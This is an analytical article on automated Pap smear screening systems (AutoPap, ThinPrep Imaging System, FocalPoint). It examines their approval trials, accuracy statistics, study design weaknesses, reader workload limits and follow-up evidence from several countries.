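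The advisers met again on January 28, 1998. The meeting notice, FDA's *Hematology and Pathology Devices Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (1998), described the device as one that would select smears for "no further review". The FDA gave less than the usual 15 days' notice because it saw "some urgency" in bringing the issue to public discussion.

This time the vote was 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*. The FDA approved the system on May 5, with the 25% ceiling, the 15% second review and the exclusion of high-risk slides. The review took 23 months, compared with seven for the quality-control version.

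The trial provided the fairer comparison that the panel had requested in 1996. It was far larger than the study of 700 specimens and used the slides that laboratories actually received. It is harder to tell whether the trial justified clearing slides without further review, because NeoPath tested all parts of the system together.

### How the trial compared the two methods

Wilbur, Prey and colleagues (1998), in *The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology*, put the same slides through two arms. In the current-practice arm, cytoscreeners read every slide and then reread a random 10% of the negatives. The slides then went through AutoPap, and the second arm began:

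- The laboratory archived about 25% of the slides, those with the lowest scores, as normal.
- Cytoscreeners read the other 75%, with a report giving each slide's ranking score.
- About 15%, taken from the highest-ranked slides, were eligible for a second reading if the first reader had called them normal.

No cytoscreener read the same slide in both arms. When the arms disagreed about a slide's diagnosis or adequacy, the slide went through a separate process to determine the truth.

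According to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, the study covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. The exact number in the later analysis of infections was 25,124, about 6,400 fewer than the figure reported when NeoPath amended its application. Failed scans and high-risk slides might explain much of the gap, which matters because a laboratory would have to deal with those slides too.

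The AutoPap arm was better at identifying abnormal slides at both ASCUS+ and LSIL+, and the differences were statistically significant. It was equivalent at identifying unsatisfactory or limited-quality slides. Specificity also improved, so the extra detection did not come from calling more normal slides abnormal.

The gain at LSIL+ doesn't by itself establish a gain for high-grade disease. LSIL+ includes high-grade slides, but low-grade ones usually outnumber them, so a method could do better at LSIL+ just by finding more low-grade lesions.

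In *Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of automated and semi-automated cervical screening devices*, a 2000 review for New Zealand, Broadstock found no evidence that the new devices improved the detection of high-grade abnormalities and recommended against introducing them there. With regular screening, most lesions missed once would be found at a later test, so a small gain in sensitivity would save very few years of life.

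### Three changes in one arm

The AutoPap arm differed from current practice in three ways: the laboratory archived a quarter of the slides, the readers knew each slide's score, and the second readings went to the most suspicious slides instead of a random sample. Archiving can't have helped find abnormal slides, and may have caused some to be missed, because nobody read the archived slides. The improvement must have come from one or both of the other changes, from the larger number of second readings, or from differences between the readers.

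An invented example shows how this could hide a loss. Suppose 10,000 slides include 400 abnormal ones, and a reader recognizes 80% of the abnormal slides at each reading. The machine puts 20 of the 400 in the archive. Of the other 380, its targeted recheck covers half of those the first reader misses, close to the share the AutoPap 300 QC achieved for low-grade changes or worse.

| Method | Found at first reading | Found at recheck | Total found |
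|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read everything, recheck 10% at random | 320 | 6 | 326 |
| Archive 25%, read the rest, recheck the highest-ranked | 304 | 30 | 334 |
| Read everything, recheck the highest-ranked | 320 | 30 | 350 |

In a trial comparing the first two methods, the AutoPap arm would have done better, with 334 abnormal slides found to 326. Archiving would have missed 16 abnormal slides, but the targeted recheck would have more than made up for them. The third method finds the most, and it was already available, since laboratories could have bought the AutoPap 300 QC and used it to choose their rechecks while still reading every slide.

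This does not mean that AutoPap's archive held 5% of the abnormal slides. It could have held almost none, in which case the second and third methods would perform about equally well. To find out, a trial would need a third arm without archiving, or a separate count of the abnormal slides in the archive. The comparison between whole arms supports the narrower claim that laboratories adopting the complete system could expect to find more abnormal slides than under the old rules.

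That may have been enough for the FDA, which was approving a system with the recheck built in. A woman benefits from better detection regardless of which part of the system produces it. But using the trial to justify automated rule-out elsewhere, without the same extra checking, is a problem.

However, archiving could have improved specificity directly. Readers sometimes call a normal slide ASCUS, so if almost all the archived slides are normal, leaving them unread prevents some false alarms. Knowing a slide's score may also have made readers less willing to call a low-scoring slide abnormal, which prevents false alarms on normal slides but risks missing abnormal ones.

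### How the trial decided which arm was right

Checking only the disagreements saved a lot of work, because nobody had to re-examine the slides that both arms called normal, which would be most of the 25,124. This is a reasonable way to compare two methods, since slides that both get wrong don't favor either. But, as with verification bias, abnormal slides that both methods miss go undetected, so both look more accurate than they are.

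The shared misses are a bigger problem for the archive. People in the current-practice arm had read the archived slides, so the trial could detect an abnormal slide that AutoPap had archived only if the reader had noticed the abnormality. Slides that both missed may be fairly common among the abnormal ones in the archive, because a few small abnormal cells are hard for either to detect. The trial was therefore much better at testing whether AutoPap did at least as well as a person than at showing how many abnormal slides the archive contained.

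Willis and colleagues explain that in studies of this kind, an independent panel reviewed the slides on which the arms disagreed and reached a consensus, so the final judgment also rested on cells. FDA guidance for makers of cytology devices acknowledged that reading cells unavoidably involved some subjectivity. A panel reduces the effect of any one person's judgment, but it can't tell whether a woman had CIN3 if the cells on her slide look harmless. That requires a biopsy or years of follow-up.

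Willis and colleagues left the trial out of their main analysis for this reason. They wanted biopsy results for at least half of the high-grade lesions. They did include it in a wider analysis, where it was the only study of AutoPap, using both the 1998 article and another from 1999. They noted that cytoscreeners made the final diagnosis in each arm, whereas in practice a pathologist would judge the abnormal slides. They also pointed out that the trial compared AutoPap with American practice, while Britain already gave every negative slide a rapid review. AutoPap's targeted recheck would have added less in Britain, and abnormalities missed in the archived slides might have been harder to make up for. Overall, they concluded in 2005 that the evidence was still insufficient to recommend automated reading.

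The people running the trial also had ties to the company. David Wilbur worked for NeoPath as well as a hospital in Rochester, New York. Several coauthors came from SmithKline Beecham and Quest Diagnostics, which had both signed agreements for AutoPap machines in 1995, according to The Dark Report. SmithKline bought ten more in June 1997. These ties are a reason to want the same result from people who had neither built nor bought AutoPap, though they don't make the results wrong, and a large trial would have been difficult without laboratories that already had the machines.

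### Infections and other incidental findings

Cytoscreeners often notice things other than cancer and precancer, such as yeast, parasites or signs of inflammation, and many laboratories report them. AutoPap wasn't designed to detect these, and no one checks for them on the slides it archives.

Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, in *AutoPap System Detection of Infections and Benign Cellular Changes*, counted what each arm reported. They treated any report from either arm as true, so the study did not penalize readers for falsely reporting an infection.

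| Finding | Reported by either arm | Current practice | AutoPap arm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All infections | 2,925 | 2,141 (73%) | 1,985 (68%) |
| Shift in bacterial flora | 1,375 | 897 | 869 |
| Candida (yeast) | 1,282 | 983 | 865 |
| Trichomonas (a sexually transmitted parasite) | 343 | 293 | 275 |
| Actinomyces (bacteria) | 17 | 8 | 12 |
| Herpes | 14 | 9 | 11 |
| Benign cellular changes | 5,156 | 3,431 (67%) | 3,276 (64%) |

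Wilbur and colleagues describe the overall detection rates as statistically equivalent. By subtraction, current practice alone reported 940 infections and the AutoPap arm alone reported 784. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this wide would arise less than once in 1,000 trials, so "equivalent" presumably means that the difference fell within a margin the researchers had set. Most of the gap came from candida, which the AutoPap arm reported 118 fewer times.

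The loss was still much smaller than one might expect from leaving a quarter of the slides unread. If the archive had held a quarter of the infections, and the readers had otherwise matched those in the current-practice arm, the AutoPap arm would have reported about 1,606. It reported 379 more. One likely reason is that infection and inflammation tend to raise a slide's score, as the Geneva researchers noticed with benign changes in general, so infected slides more often went to a person. The extra rechecking may also have helped.

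Pap slides were an unreliable test for infection even without AutoPap, and human readers often disagreed with each other. Only 1,201 of the 2,925 infections (41%) were reported in both arms. Archiving explains some of the disagreement, but not the 784 infections that current practice missed, because people in that arm had read every slide.

Missing these infections was also less serious than missing a precancer. Yeast is usually a minor problem, and a woman with symptoms can have a proper test for it. Trichomonas matters more because it is treatable and spreads between partners, and the AutoPap arm reported 18 fewer cases of it out of 343. A clinician who relied on Pap reports to detect trichomonas would need to know which negative reports came from slides that nobody had read.

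## Guided reading: the ThinPrep Imaging System and the FocalPoint Guided Screener

A laboratory can save reading time by clearing slides or by shortening the reading of every slide. In guided reading, a machine picks out a few fields of view and a cytoscreener looks at those first. She reports the slide as negative if they all look normal and reads the whole slide if anything looks suspicious. PAPNET had already used a version of this idea, with images on a monitor. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved on June 6, 2003, instead moves a microscope to the chosen fields on the slide. Cytyc, a Massachusetts company, developed the system, which Hologic now owns.

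### How the ThinPrep imager works

The imager handles only ThinPrep slides, and laboratories must use Cytyc's stain. According to Cytyc's product label, *Imaging System*, the software finds cells and cell groups of interest by their features and the darkness of their nuclei. Abnormal nuclei usually stain darker than normal ones, so staining must be consistent for the software to compare them reliably.

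Staff load up to 250 slides into an image processor, which scans each one and stores the coordinates of 22 fields. A cytoscreener later puts the slide on a review scope, a microscope with a motorized stage. The scope reads the slide's number, retrieves the coordinates and moves to the next field each time she presses a key. If she marks a field as abnormal, the scope moves across the whole area of cells so that she can review it. A full review covers about 120 fields, so she views less than a fifth as many on a slide that looks normal.

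The imager ranks places within a slide but does not score the slide as a whole. Kitchener and colleagues note that it therefore can't select slides to archive or to recheck. It picks 22 fields that a person must examine, whether the slide is normal or contains many cancer cells.

In guided reading, a person looks at at least part of every slide. If 900 of 1,000 slides look normal in the selected fields and the other 100 are read in full, the readers skip about 88,000 of the 120,000 fields, or 74%. A laboratory that clears 250 slides as "no further review" and reads the other 750 in full skips only 25%. Although guided reading leaves more area unread, someone sees the most suspicious part of each slide and would probably notice if the slide were nearly empty.

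Guided reading can miss an abnormal slide in two ways. In a location error, the machine fails to show the reader the abnormal cells. In an interpretation error, the machine shows the cells but the reader misjudges them. Better software can reduce location errors, but interpretation errors depend mainly on the reader.

### Why 22 fields

Cytyc chose the number of fields after a small experiment. Two cytotechnologists read 208 slides by hand and then read them again on the imager with different numbers of fields, according to the FDA's approval summary, reprinted in Innolitics' *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM*.

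| Reading | Abnormal slides missed by reader A | Abnormal slides missed by reader B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manual | 3 | 0 |
| Imager, 15 fields | 4 | 3 |
| Imager, 20 fields | 2 | 1 |
| Imager, 25 fields | 5 | 2 |

Cytyc chose 20 fields and added two more from a program that looks for clusters. The numbers are too small to show that 20 is the best choice. Both readers missed more slides with 25 fields than with 20, although the 25 presumably included the same 20. If so, the extra misses were interpretation errors, and the results reflect the readers' inconsistency as much as the software's performance.

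A second test used 33 slides from women with biopsy-confirmed cancer, some with as few as 5 to 20 cancer cells. The 22 fields included abnormal cells on every slide, though on two slides these cells were atypical or precancerous, not cancerous. The result is encouraging, but no misses in 33 slides is still compatible with a true miss rate of almost 9%.

In a third test, Cytyc scanned 50 abnormal slides five times each. A cytotechnologist saw abnormal cells in an average of 18.9 of the 22 fields, and never in fewer than four. Recognizing one such field is enough to trigger a full review, so location errors should be rare on slides like these, though slides with very few abnormal cells are harder.

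### The ThinPrep approval study

Biscotti and colleagues ran the main study, sponsored by Cytyc, at four American laboratories. They enrolled 10,742 women and analyzed the slides of 9,550. The largest excluded group was 732 slides (7.1%) that the imager could not read, most often because of air bubbles.

At each laboratory, two cytotechnologists each read slides manually and then, at least 48 days later, read the same slides with the imager, without seeing the earlier results. This design removes differences in skill between readers from the comparison, which was not possible in the 1998 AutoPap trial. But manual reading always came first, so any improvement with practice during the study would have favored the imager.

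Three independent pathologists then judged all the slides on which the two readings disagreed, all those that both readings called abnormal, and a random 5% of those that both called normal. The FDA's summary gives these results:

| Threshold | Manual sensitivity | Guided sensitivity | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ASCUS+ | 75.6% | 82.0% | +6.4 points (2.6 to 10.0) |
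| LSIL+ | 79.7% | 79.2% | −0.5 points (−5.0 to 4.0) |
| HSIL+ | 74.1% | 79.9% | +5.8 points (−1.1 to 12.6) |

Only the gain at ASCUS+ was statistically significant, and most of it came from ASCUS, the mildest category. Readers called 44 fewer abnormal slides negative with guided reading than with manual reading, and 38 of the 44 were ASCUS. Guided reading was probably no worse for high-grade disease. Of 138 HSIL slides, readers called two negative with the imager and six without it. Specificity was about the same or slightly better.

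The difference in sensitivity at ASCUS+ also varied between laboratories, from 2.8 percentage points in favor of manual reading to 14.4 in favor of the imager. The imager's advantage was largest where manual sensitivity was lowest, so it may mainly help weaker readers, but four laboratories are too few to tell.

The 5% check improved on the AutoPap trial, which had no such check. It covered 428 of the 8,550 slides that were normal on both readings and found three ASCUS and nothing worse. At that rate, both methods would have missed about 60 ASCUS slides in total. Finding no HSIL among the 428 doesn't rule out several dozen HSIL slides among all 8,550, which would be a large number compared with the 139 HSIL+ slides in the analysis. The reference standard was again a panel's reading of the cells rather than a biopsy.

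Readers also reported fewer incidental findings with the imager. They recorded benign cellular changes, including infections and inflammation, in 293 women, 28% fewer than the 405 recorded with manual reading. This drop was far larger than the one in the AutoPap arm of the 1998 trial, where a quarter of the slides went unread. The two trials may have counted these findings differently, but looking at every slide did not ensure that readers noticed everything they would have noticed in a full reading.

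After the trial, Cytyc changed the hardware and software. It tested the new version on slides from 537 women, including known abnormal cases it had added. Sensitivity for HSIL+ was 74.4% with the imager and 63.4% without it, and this time the difference was significant.

Hologic later combined the scanner and microscope in one machine, which scans a slide in about 90 seconds and still shows 22 fields. Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information* reports that in the company's trial, sensitivity for HSIL+ was 67.5% with the new machine and 59.6% with the old one. The old imager's sensitivity was 79.9% in Biscotti's study. The later trial used different readers and a set of slides of which half were abnormal, so the drop is little evidence about the machine's performance, and sensitivity in one study is a poor guide to sensitivity in another.

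### The FocalPoint Guided Screener

FocalPoint's makers added guided reading to a machine that already ranked slides. The Guided Screener is a computer-linked microscope with a motorized stage that takes the reader to 10 fields on each slide marked for review. If the reader sees abnormal cells in any of them, they read the whole slide. Slides in the "no further review" category have no selected fields.

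A laboratory can use FocalPoint to save time by clearing some slides without further review and reading only part of most of the others.

Wilbur and colleagues tested the Guided Screener on 12,313 slides in a second large trial, separate from their 1998 study of AutoPap. They compared guided reading, together with FocalPoint's selection of slides for rechecking, with manual reading and manual rechecking. Kitchener and colleagues summarize the results:

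| Threshold | Manual sensitivity | Guided sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LSIL+ | 76.4% | 86.1% | −1.9 points |
| HSIL+ | 65.7% | 85.3% | −2.6 points |

At ASCUS+, neither sensitivity nor specificity differed significantly. For high-grade disease, sensitivity rose much more than in the ThinPrep study, but specificity fell. If 100 of 10,000 slides were truly HSIL+, guided reading at these rates would find about 20 more of them and produce about 257 more false positives. That may be worthwhile, since missing a high-grade lesion is worse than an unnecessary colposcopy, but clinics would need enough appointments to handle the extra referrals.

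In this trial, the share of HSIL+ slides missed fell from about 34% with manual reading to 15% with guided reading, while the negative predictive value rose only from 99.4% to 99.7%.

As in the 1998 trial, part of the gain may have come from the targeted rechecks rather than the 10 fields. Manual readers also missed a third of the HSIL+ slides, so a laboratory with better manual reading might gain much less.

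### Separating the imager from the slide

Researchers outside the companies often compared the ThinPrep imager with manual reading of conventional smears. This comparison was relevant to laboratories replacing the old test with the new one. But because both the slide and the reading method differed, it can't show which change caused any difference in results.

*Accuracy of reading liquid based cytology slides using the ThinPrep Imager* (Davey, d'Assuncao and colleagues, 2007) was the largest study to check such disagreements against biopsies for both methods. It covered 55,164 split samples at a Sydney laboratory. In a split sample, the clinician smears cells onto a conventional slide, then rinses what remains on the brush into a vial for the liquid-based slide. Cytologists read the two slides independently, the liquid-based one with the imager and the conventional one by hand.

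The researchers looked for biopsy results when only one of the two slides showed CIN1 or worse:

| Slide showing the abnormality | Women | Biopsies | CIN2+ confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imager-read ThinPrep only | 550 | 380 | 133 |
| Conventional only | 294 | 210 | 62 |

Imager-read cytology found 71 more cases of CIN2+, or 1.29 per 1,000 women, but led to 170 more biopsies. It also reduced the share of unsatisfactory slides from 3.1% to 1.8%. These biopsy results are better evidence than a panel's opinion of the cells. A similar share of women had biopsies in both groups, and a pathologist who reread the biopsies without knowing the cytology results also found more disease in the imager group. The liquid-based slides did better even though they were made from leftover cells, which Davey and colleagues thought might put them at a disadvantage.

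However, no one read the ThinPrep slides by hand, so the study could not separate the effects of the preparation and the imager. Halford and colleagues' study of 87,284 split samples had the same limitation. Among 1,083 biopsy-confirmed high-grade lesions, 96.0% of imager-read slides showed ASCUS or worse, compared with 91.6% of conventional slides.

Roberts and colleagues included the missing comparison. They used 11,416 split samples and had the ThinPrep slides read both manually and with the imager. These were the false negatives for high-grade disease, according to Kitchener and colleagues:

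| Slide | Reading | False negatives |
|---|---|---:|
| Conventional | Manual | 28 |
| ThinPrep | Manual | 9 |
| ThinPrep | Imager | 14 |

Manual reading of the ThinPrep slides (middle row) had a sensitivity of 86.8% for high-grade disease, compared with 81.1% when the same slides were read with the imager. These percentages imply only about 70 cases, so the difference of five misses could easily be chance. The imager seems to halve the number of misses if only the first and last rows are compared, but the study does not support the idea that the imager itself improved detection.

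The imager may have contributed to the gain Davey found in Sydney, since liquid-based preparation alone may make little difference to sensitivity. MSAC's review for the Australian government, *Automation-assisted and liquid-based cytology for cervical cancer screening* (2009), cites a pooled analysis in which liquid-based slides were only 3% more sensitive for CIN2+ than conventional ones at the LSIL+ threshold, with a confidence interval from 4% less sensitive to 11% more. MSAC found no eligible studies that compared FocalPoint reading of liquid-based slides with manual reading of conventional ones.

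### Before and after the imager arrived

Other laboratories compared their results before and after they installed the ThinPrep imager. In five such studies that Kitchener and colleagues list, the rate of HSIL results rose by 20% to 70%. If a laboratory replaces conventional smears with imager-read ThinPrep slides in one step, a before-and-after study mixes the effects of the new slides and the imager, as a split-sample study does. These five studies used liquid-based slides in both periods, but the stain, the women screened or the care that readers took could have changed, for example.

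*Introduction of the Thin Prep Imaging System™ (TIS)* (Chivukula, Saad and colleagues, 2007) describes how a Pittsburgh hospital trained its staff. The hospital had each of its 17 cytotechnologists manually rescreen 200 slides that they had called negative with the imager. This is a sensible precaution, but people may read more carefully for a while when their work is checked so closely.

Biscotti's study gives reason to doubt that the imager caused most of these increases. When the same people read the same 9,550 slides both ways, they reported HSIL on 140 slides with the imager and 151 without it. Changes in ASCUS results are also inconsistent, with a 16% fall in Miller and colleagues' before-and-after study, but *Does the ThinPrep Imaging System increase the detection of high-risk HPV-positive ASC-US* cites increases of 34% and 46% elsewhere.

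The best evidence on the other side comes from Lozano, who reported a 38% rise in HSIL results. Biopsies confirmed CIN2+ in 84% of the women with these results before the change and 83% after it. If readers had just become quicker to call a slide high-grade, the share confirmed should have fallen. So either readers were finding more real disease, or more of the women had it.

In a small Turkish study, *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging* (Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues, 2020), one inexperienced doctor read the same 1,500 ThinPrep slides manually and with the imager. The doctor identified 45 of 56 abnormal slides with the imager and 35 without it, but false alarms rose from 6 to 19. One trainee can't represent a whole laboratory, though the result fits the idea that weaker readers benefit most. The imager initially rejected about 300 slides,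 mainly because of bubbles. After staff cleaned those slides and replaced the coverslips, it still rejected about 70.

### Evaluations in Scotland, Wales and Denmark

The Scottish government commissioned a feasibility study that began in 2008. Six laboratories set out to compare 40,000 ThinPrep slides read manually with 40,000 read with the imager. Two scanned the slides, and the other four only reviewed them. Because both groups of slides used ThinPrep, the preparation method could not explain any difference in results. Kitchener and colleagues report that in the first two phases the imager performed as well as manual reading.

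The Welsh evaluation of FocalPoint was less favorable. *An evaluation of the quality improvement potential of computer assisted screening technology* (Nuttall, 2018) describes three studies at four laboratories between 2006 and 2011. The British screening program did not allow laboratories to use the machine for first readings during the Manchester trial. The researchers therefore had cytoscreeners look only at the 10 selected fields and compared their answers with the final manual report.

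| Abnormality | 10 fields only | Full manual reading | Program minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-grade | 90.1% | 98.5% | 95% |
| All grades | 76.2% | 87.1% | 90% |

Nuttall thought that restricting readers to 10 fields put FocalPoint at a disadvantage. That is a fair point about grading, since a reader can grade a slide better after seeing all of it, but it explains less about the missed slides, because in normal use the reader would also stop after 10 normal-looking fields. A bigger problem is that the manual report was the standard, so an abnormality that only the guided reader noticed would not have counted in the machine's favor.

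Three years later, doctors had found CIN2+ in 0.53% of the women in the guided group and 0.39% of those in the manual group. Guided reading may have missed more disease, but the women may also have differed from the start. Each woman's group depended on when her sample arrived and whether the machine was available, and two of the laboratories had unusually high levels of high-grade disease for part of the study.

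Reviewing the same 10 fields worked better as a quick check, with a sensitivity of 90.1% for high-grade abnormalities, compared with 85.6% for a rapid manual look at the whole slide. Both methods took about a minute and a half. The Welsh results therefore support guided reading more as a second look than as a replacement for the first.

According to Nuttall, Rebolj and colleagues (2015) reported better performance with computer-assisted reading in Denmark, but found that performance varied between systems. Results from ThinPrep's 22 fields therefore can't be assumed to apply to FocalPoint's 10, or vice versa. The Manchester trial compared manual and guided reading of the same liquid-based slides and found guided reading 8% less sensitive for CIN2+.

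### How fast people should read

The clearest benefit of guided reading was speed. The eight cytotechnologists in Biscotti's study all read faster with the imager. The FDA's summary converts their average rates to an eight-hour day:

| Laboratory | Manual slides per day | Guided slides per day | Hours actually spent on guided reading per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 69 | 153 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 68 | 109 | 7.8 |
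| 3 | 80 | 204 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 69 | 138 | 5.1 |

Based on these figures, the company and the FDA agreed on a limit of 200 slides in 24 hours, twice the federal limit for manual reading. The slides had to be read over at least eight hours, which allows an average of at least 2.4 minutes per slide, including any full reviews.

The limit looks generous. Only one laboratory averaged more than 200 slides a day, and its readers used the imager for only four and a half hours a day. Its average of 204 was extrapolated to an eight-hour day, on the assumption that they could have kept up the same pace. Readers averaged 109 slides at the only laboratory where they used the imager for nearly a full day. The FDA concluded that faster reading had not reduced accuracy, and the fastest laboratory had good sensitivity, but no one in the study read at a rate of 200 slides a day for a full working day.

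Cytyc reduced the limit in proportion for shorter shifts, so someone who used the imager for six hours could read up to 150 slides (6 × 200 ÷ 8). The total of 200 included slides that needed a full review, but full reviews also had to stay within the federal limit of 100. This left a loophole that allowed a person to look at the selected fields on 200 slides and read 100 of them in full. That person would view about 16,400 fields in a day, compared with 12,000 for someone reading 100 slides by hand.

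The FDA later told laboratories to count guided slides toward the ordinary limit of 100. A slide counts as half if the reader looks only at the selected fields, and as one and a half if she then reads the whole slide. If a tenth of slides need a full review, 200 slides count as 120, and the most she could read within the limit is 166.

There is some evidence that heavy workloads cause misses. Özcan and colleagues cite work by Renshaw and Elsheikh, who found that the imager's performance for HSIL+ fell as workload rose, after adjusting for the number of abnormal slides. This correlation doesn't prove that speed caused the misses, since laboratories with high quotas may differ in other ways. But that explanation is plausible, because a reader who hurries through the 22 fields the imager selects can easily overlook abnormal cells in them. Lozano suggested the opposite effect, that the imager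 makes people more meticulous. Both could be true, depending on whether a laboratory uses the time saved to examine each slide more carefully or to read more slides.

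## Following up cleared slides in Italy, Australia and elsewhere

The 1998 trial could not show how many abnormal slides AutoPap had archived, because nobody counted them separately. To find out, some later researchers had people look at the cleared slides, others compared the machine's rankings with ordinary readings, and a few tracked which women were later found to have precancer. Much of this work came from Italy. Bulgaresi and Troni, who led two of the Italian studies, also coauthored a third, from the Florence screening program.

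### A quick look at 24,503 cleared slides

In a study by Bulgaresi and colleagues, people did a rapid review of 24,503 slides that AutoPap had marked "no further review". According to Kitchener and colleagues, the reviewers called 98.6% negative, 0.4% inadequate, and 0.4% ASCUS of a kind that probably reflected a harmless reaction. They saw changes that might be precancer or worse on 31 slides, about 1 in 800. These slides were checked again before the women were referred for colposcopy.

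From these results the researchers estimated a negative predictive value of 99.99%, which corresponds to two or three women with disease out of 24,503. Follow-up was incomplete, as only 83.3% of the women referred for colposcopy went and only 51.6% of those asked to have a repeat smear had one. If the women who missed follow-up had disease as often as those who attended, full attendance would at most have doubled the number of cases, and the predictive value would still have been about 99.98%.

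The larger gap is that the estimate counts as healthy the roughly 24,000 women whose slides looked normal to the reviewers, although nobody examined the women themselves. As in the 1998 trial, it leaves out any cases that both the machine and the person missed. Nuttall lists published estimates of the sensitivity of rapid review ranging from 15% to 92%.

It is better to compare the result with the number of cases expected in randomly chosen slides. In the Florence study, 32 of 14,145 women (0.23%) turned out to have high-grade CIN. At that rate, 24,503 randomly chosen slides would have included about 55 cases. Even if the rapid reviewers caught only 15% of the cases among the cleared slides, three confirmed cases would imply about 20 in total. So AutoPap was probably clearing slides with much less disease than average. But 20 missed cases would be far worse than three, even though the negative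 predictive value would still be 99.92%.

### Reading the same smears twice

*A feasibility study of the use of the AutoPap screening system* (Confortini, Bonardi and colleagues, 2003) compared manual and AutoPap-assisted readings of 14,145 conventional smears in Florence. AutoPap cleared 2,398 smears (16.9%) and could not reliably analyze 1,818 (12.8%). Experienced staff read every smear by hand. Three or four days later, the same person reread the smears that AutoPap had not cleared, using a map of the areas it had flagged as most suspicious.

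| Result | Manual reading | AutoPap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inadequate smear | 188 | 125 |
| Repeat smear after six months | 330 | 222 |
| Referral to colposcopy | 179 | 147 |
| High-grade CIN detected | 31 | 30 |

AutoPap missed two of the 32 cases and manual reading missed one, which is no real difference. Even if both of AutoPap's misses were on cleared slides, clearing the same number of slides at random would have missed about five cases. With AutoPap, 32 fewer women were sent to colposcopy and 108 fewer were asked to come back for another smear. The drop in inadequate smears is harder to interpret, because no one looks at the cleared slides and could notice a poor sample.

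The study treated each woman's worst biopsy result as her true diagnosis. But women whose smears looked normal both times had no biopsy, so the study could not detect lesions that both methods missed. The short gap between readings may also have helped AutoPap, since a reader could well remember a worrying smear from a few days earlier. Biscotti's readers waited at least 48 days between readings.

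In Adelaide, Stevens, Milne and colleagues (2004) compared the two methods on 6,000 conventional smears in *Effectiveness of autopapsystem location-guided screening in the evaluation of cervical cytology smears*. They accepted the shared diagnosis as true when the readings agreed, and an internal panel decided when they didn't. AutoPap cleared 986 slides, of which 11 (1.1%) were not normal by this standard.

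In total, the AutoPap arm missed 92 abnormal slides and found 35 that manual reading had missed. All but about five of the 92 were low-grade, so at most about five of the 11 problem slides in the cleared group could have been high-grade. At least 81 of the missed slides were outside the cleared group, so changing the rules for clearing slides could have prevented only a small share of the misses. Stevens and colleagues concluded that AutoPap was at least equivalent for high-grade smears but worse at detecting low-grade abnormalities, unsatisfactory smears and organisms.

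The figure of 975 is a maximum, because if the manual reader overlooked abnormal cells on a slide that AutoPap had cleared, the two readings agreed and the slide counted as normal.

### Where the abnormal slides ranked

Other researchers started with the abnormal slides and checked where the machine had ranked them. In Geneva, Vassilakos and colleagues treated the original manual diagnosis as correct for 8,688 liquid-based slides. These included 47 high-grade slides, which matters when interpreting the zeros in the table.

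| AutoPap category | Share of LSIL slides | Share of HSIL slides |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quintile 1 | 47.4% | 85.2% |
| Quintile 2 | 20.8% | 12.7% |
| Quintile 3 | 10.6% | 2.1% |
| Quintile 4 | 10.1% | 0% |
| Quintile 5 | 5.3% | 0% |
| No further review | 5.8% | 0% |

Judging by the size of the other groups, AutoPap cleared about 23% of all the slides. Random selection would have cleared about 23% of the LSIL slides instead of 5.8%, and about 11 of the 47 HSIL slides instead of none, so the ranking clearly works. However, a machine that cleared 6% of high-grade slides would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of clearing none in a set of 47.

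Manual reading was the reference standard, as in the Welsh comparison of guided reading, so a slide with a high-grade lesion that the cytoscreener missed counted as normal, however the machine ranked it.

The Geneva group proposed adding an HPV test to clear more slides. A laboratory would archive any HPV-negative slide in quintile 4, quintile 5 or the cleared category. They estimated that this would cover about half of all slides, including only eight with ASCUS and eight with LSIL. The estimate of half is partly a projection, because the laboratory had tested only some of the women with normal slides.

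Passamonti and colleagues ran 37,306 consecutive conventional smears through FocalPoint and then had people rapidly screen every slide, including the cleared ones. Of the CIN2+ cases they confirmed, 91% had slides in the high-risk quintiles. The other 9% could have had slides in the lower quintiles, which people still read, or among the cleared slides. Readers who examined the selected fields sent 97% of the known HSIL+ slides for full manual review. Cleared slides have no selected fields, so at most 3% of the known HSIL+ slides could have been cleared.

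Biopsy results were available for only 67% of the slides with abnormalities. If both the guided reading and the rapid screen missed a woman's lesion, she would not have been among the cases.

*Performance of the AutoPap Primary Screening System* (Alasio, 2001) covers 14,779 consecutive smears. AutoPap cleared 2,912, and none of these showed a significant abnormality. All the slides from women with biopsy-confirmed HSIL or invasive cancer were in the top two quintiles. This is the cleanest result of the group, but the abstract describes manual screening only for the slides that AutoPap marked for review, so it is unclear how carefully anyone checked the cleared ones.

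In a study by Parker and colleagues, sponsored by FocalPoint's maker, the top quintile held only 58% of the HSIL+ slides, compared with 85.2% of HSIL slides in Geneva. Parker's team used 1,275 liquid-based slides to which they had added abnormal cases. FocalPoint still sent all the HSIL slides for review.

### Waiting for the next smear

All these studies depended on someone noticing abnormal cells on the original slide. Suppose a woman has CIN3 but her slide contains only six abnormal cells. AutoPap clears it, and the person checking it also sees nothing wrong. A study based on that check would count the slide as correctly cleared. But if the lesion persists, her next smear may contain many more abnormal cells, and a biopsy can then confirm the disease. The next screen can therefore reveal disease that both the machine and the human reader missed.

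Follow-up smears are an imperfect measure of how many lesions the first reading missed. Some lesions disappear before the next smear, others develop after the first, and some are missed because the first sample didn't pick up the abnormal cells. Researchers therefore need a comparison group of similar women whose first slides people read as negative. New lesions and sampling misses should be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in their follow-up results would suggest a difference in how accurately the first slides were read.

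Troni and colleagues used this design with 33,646 women whose first result, from either AutoPap or manual reading, was negative. About 30% had been randomized to manual reading. Of the 33,646 women, 30,658 (91%) returned for another smear. The researchers found no significant difference in CIN2+ between the two groups.

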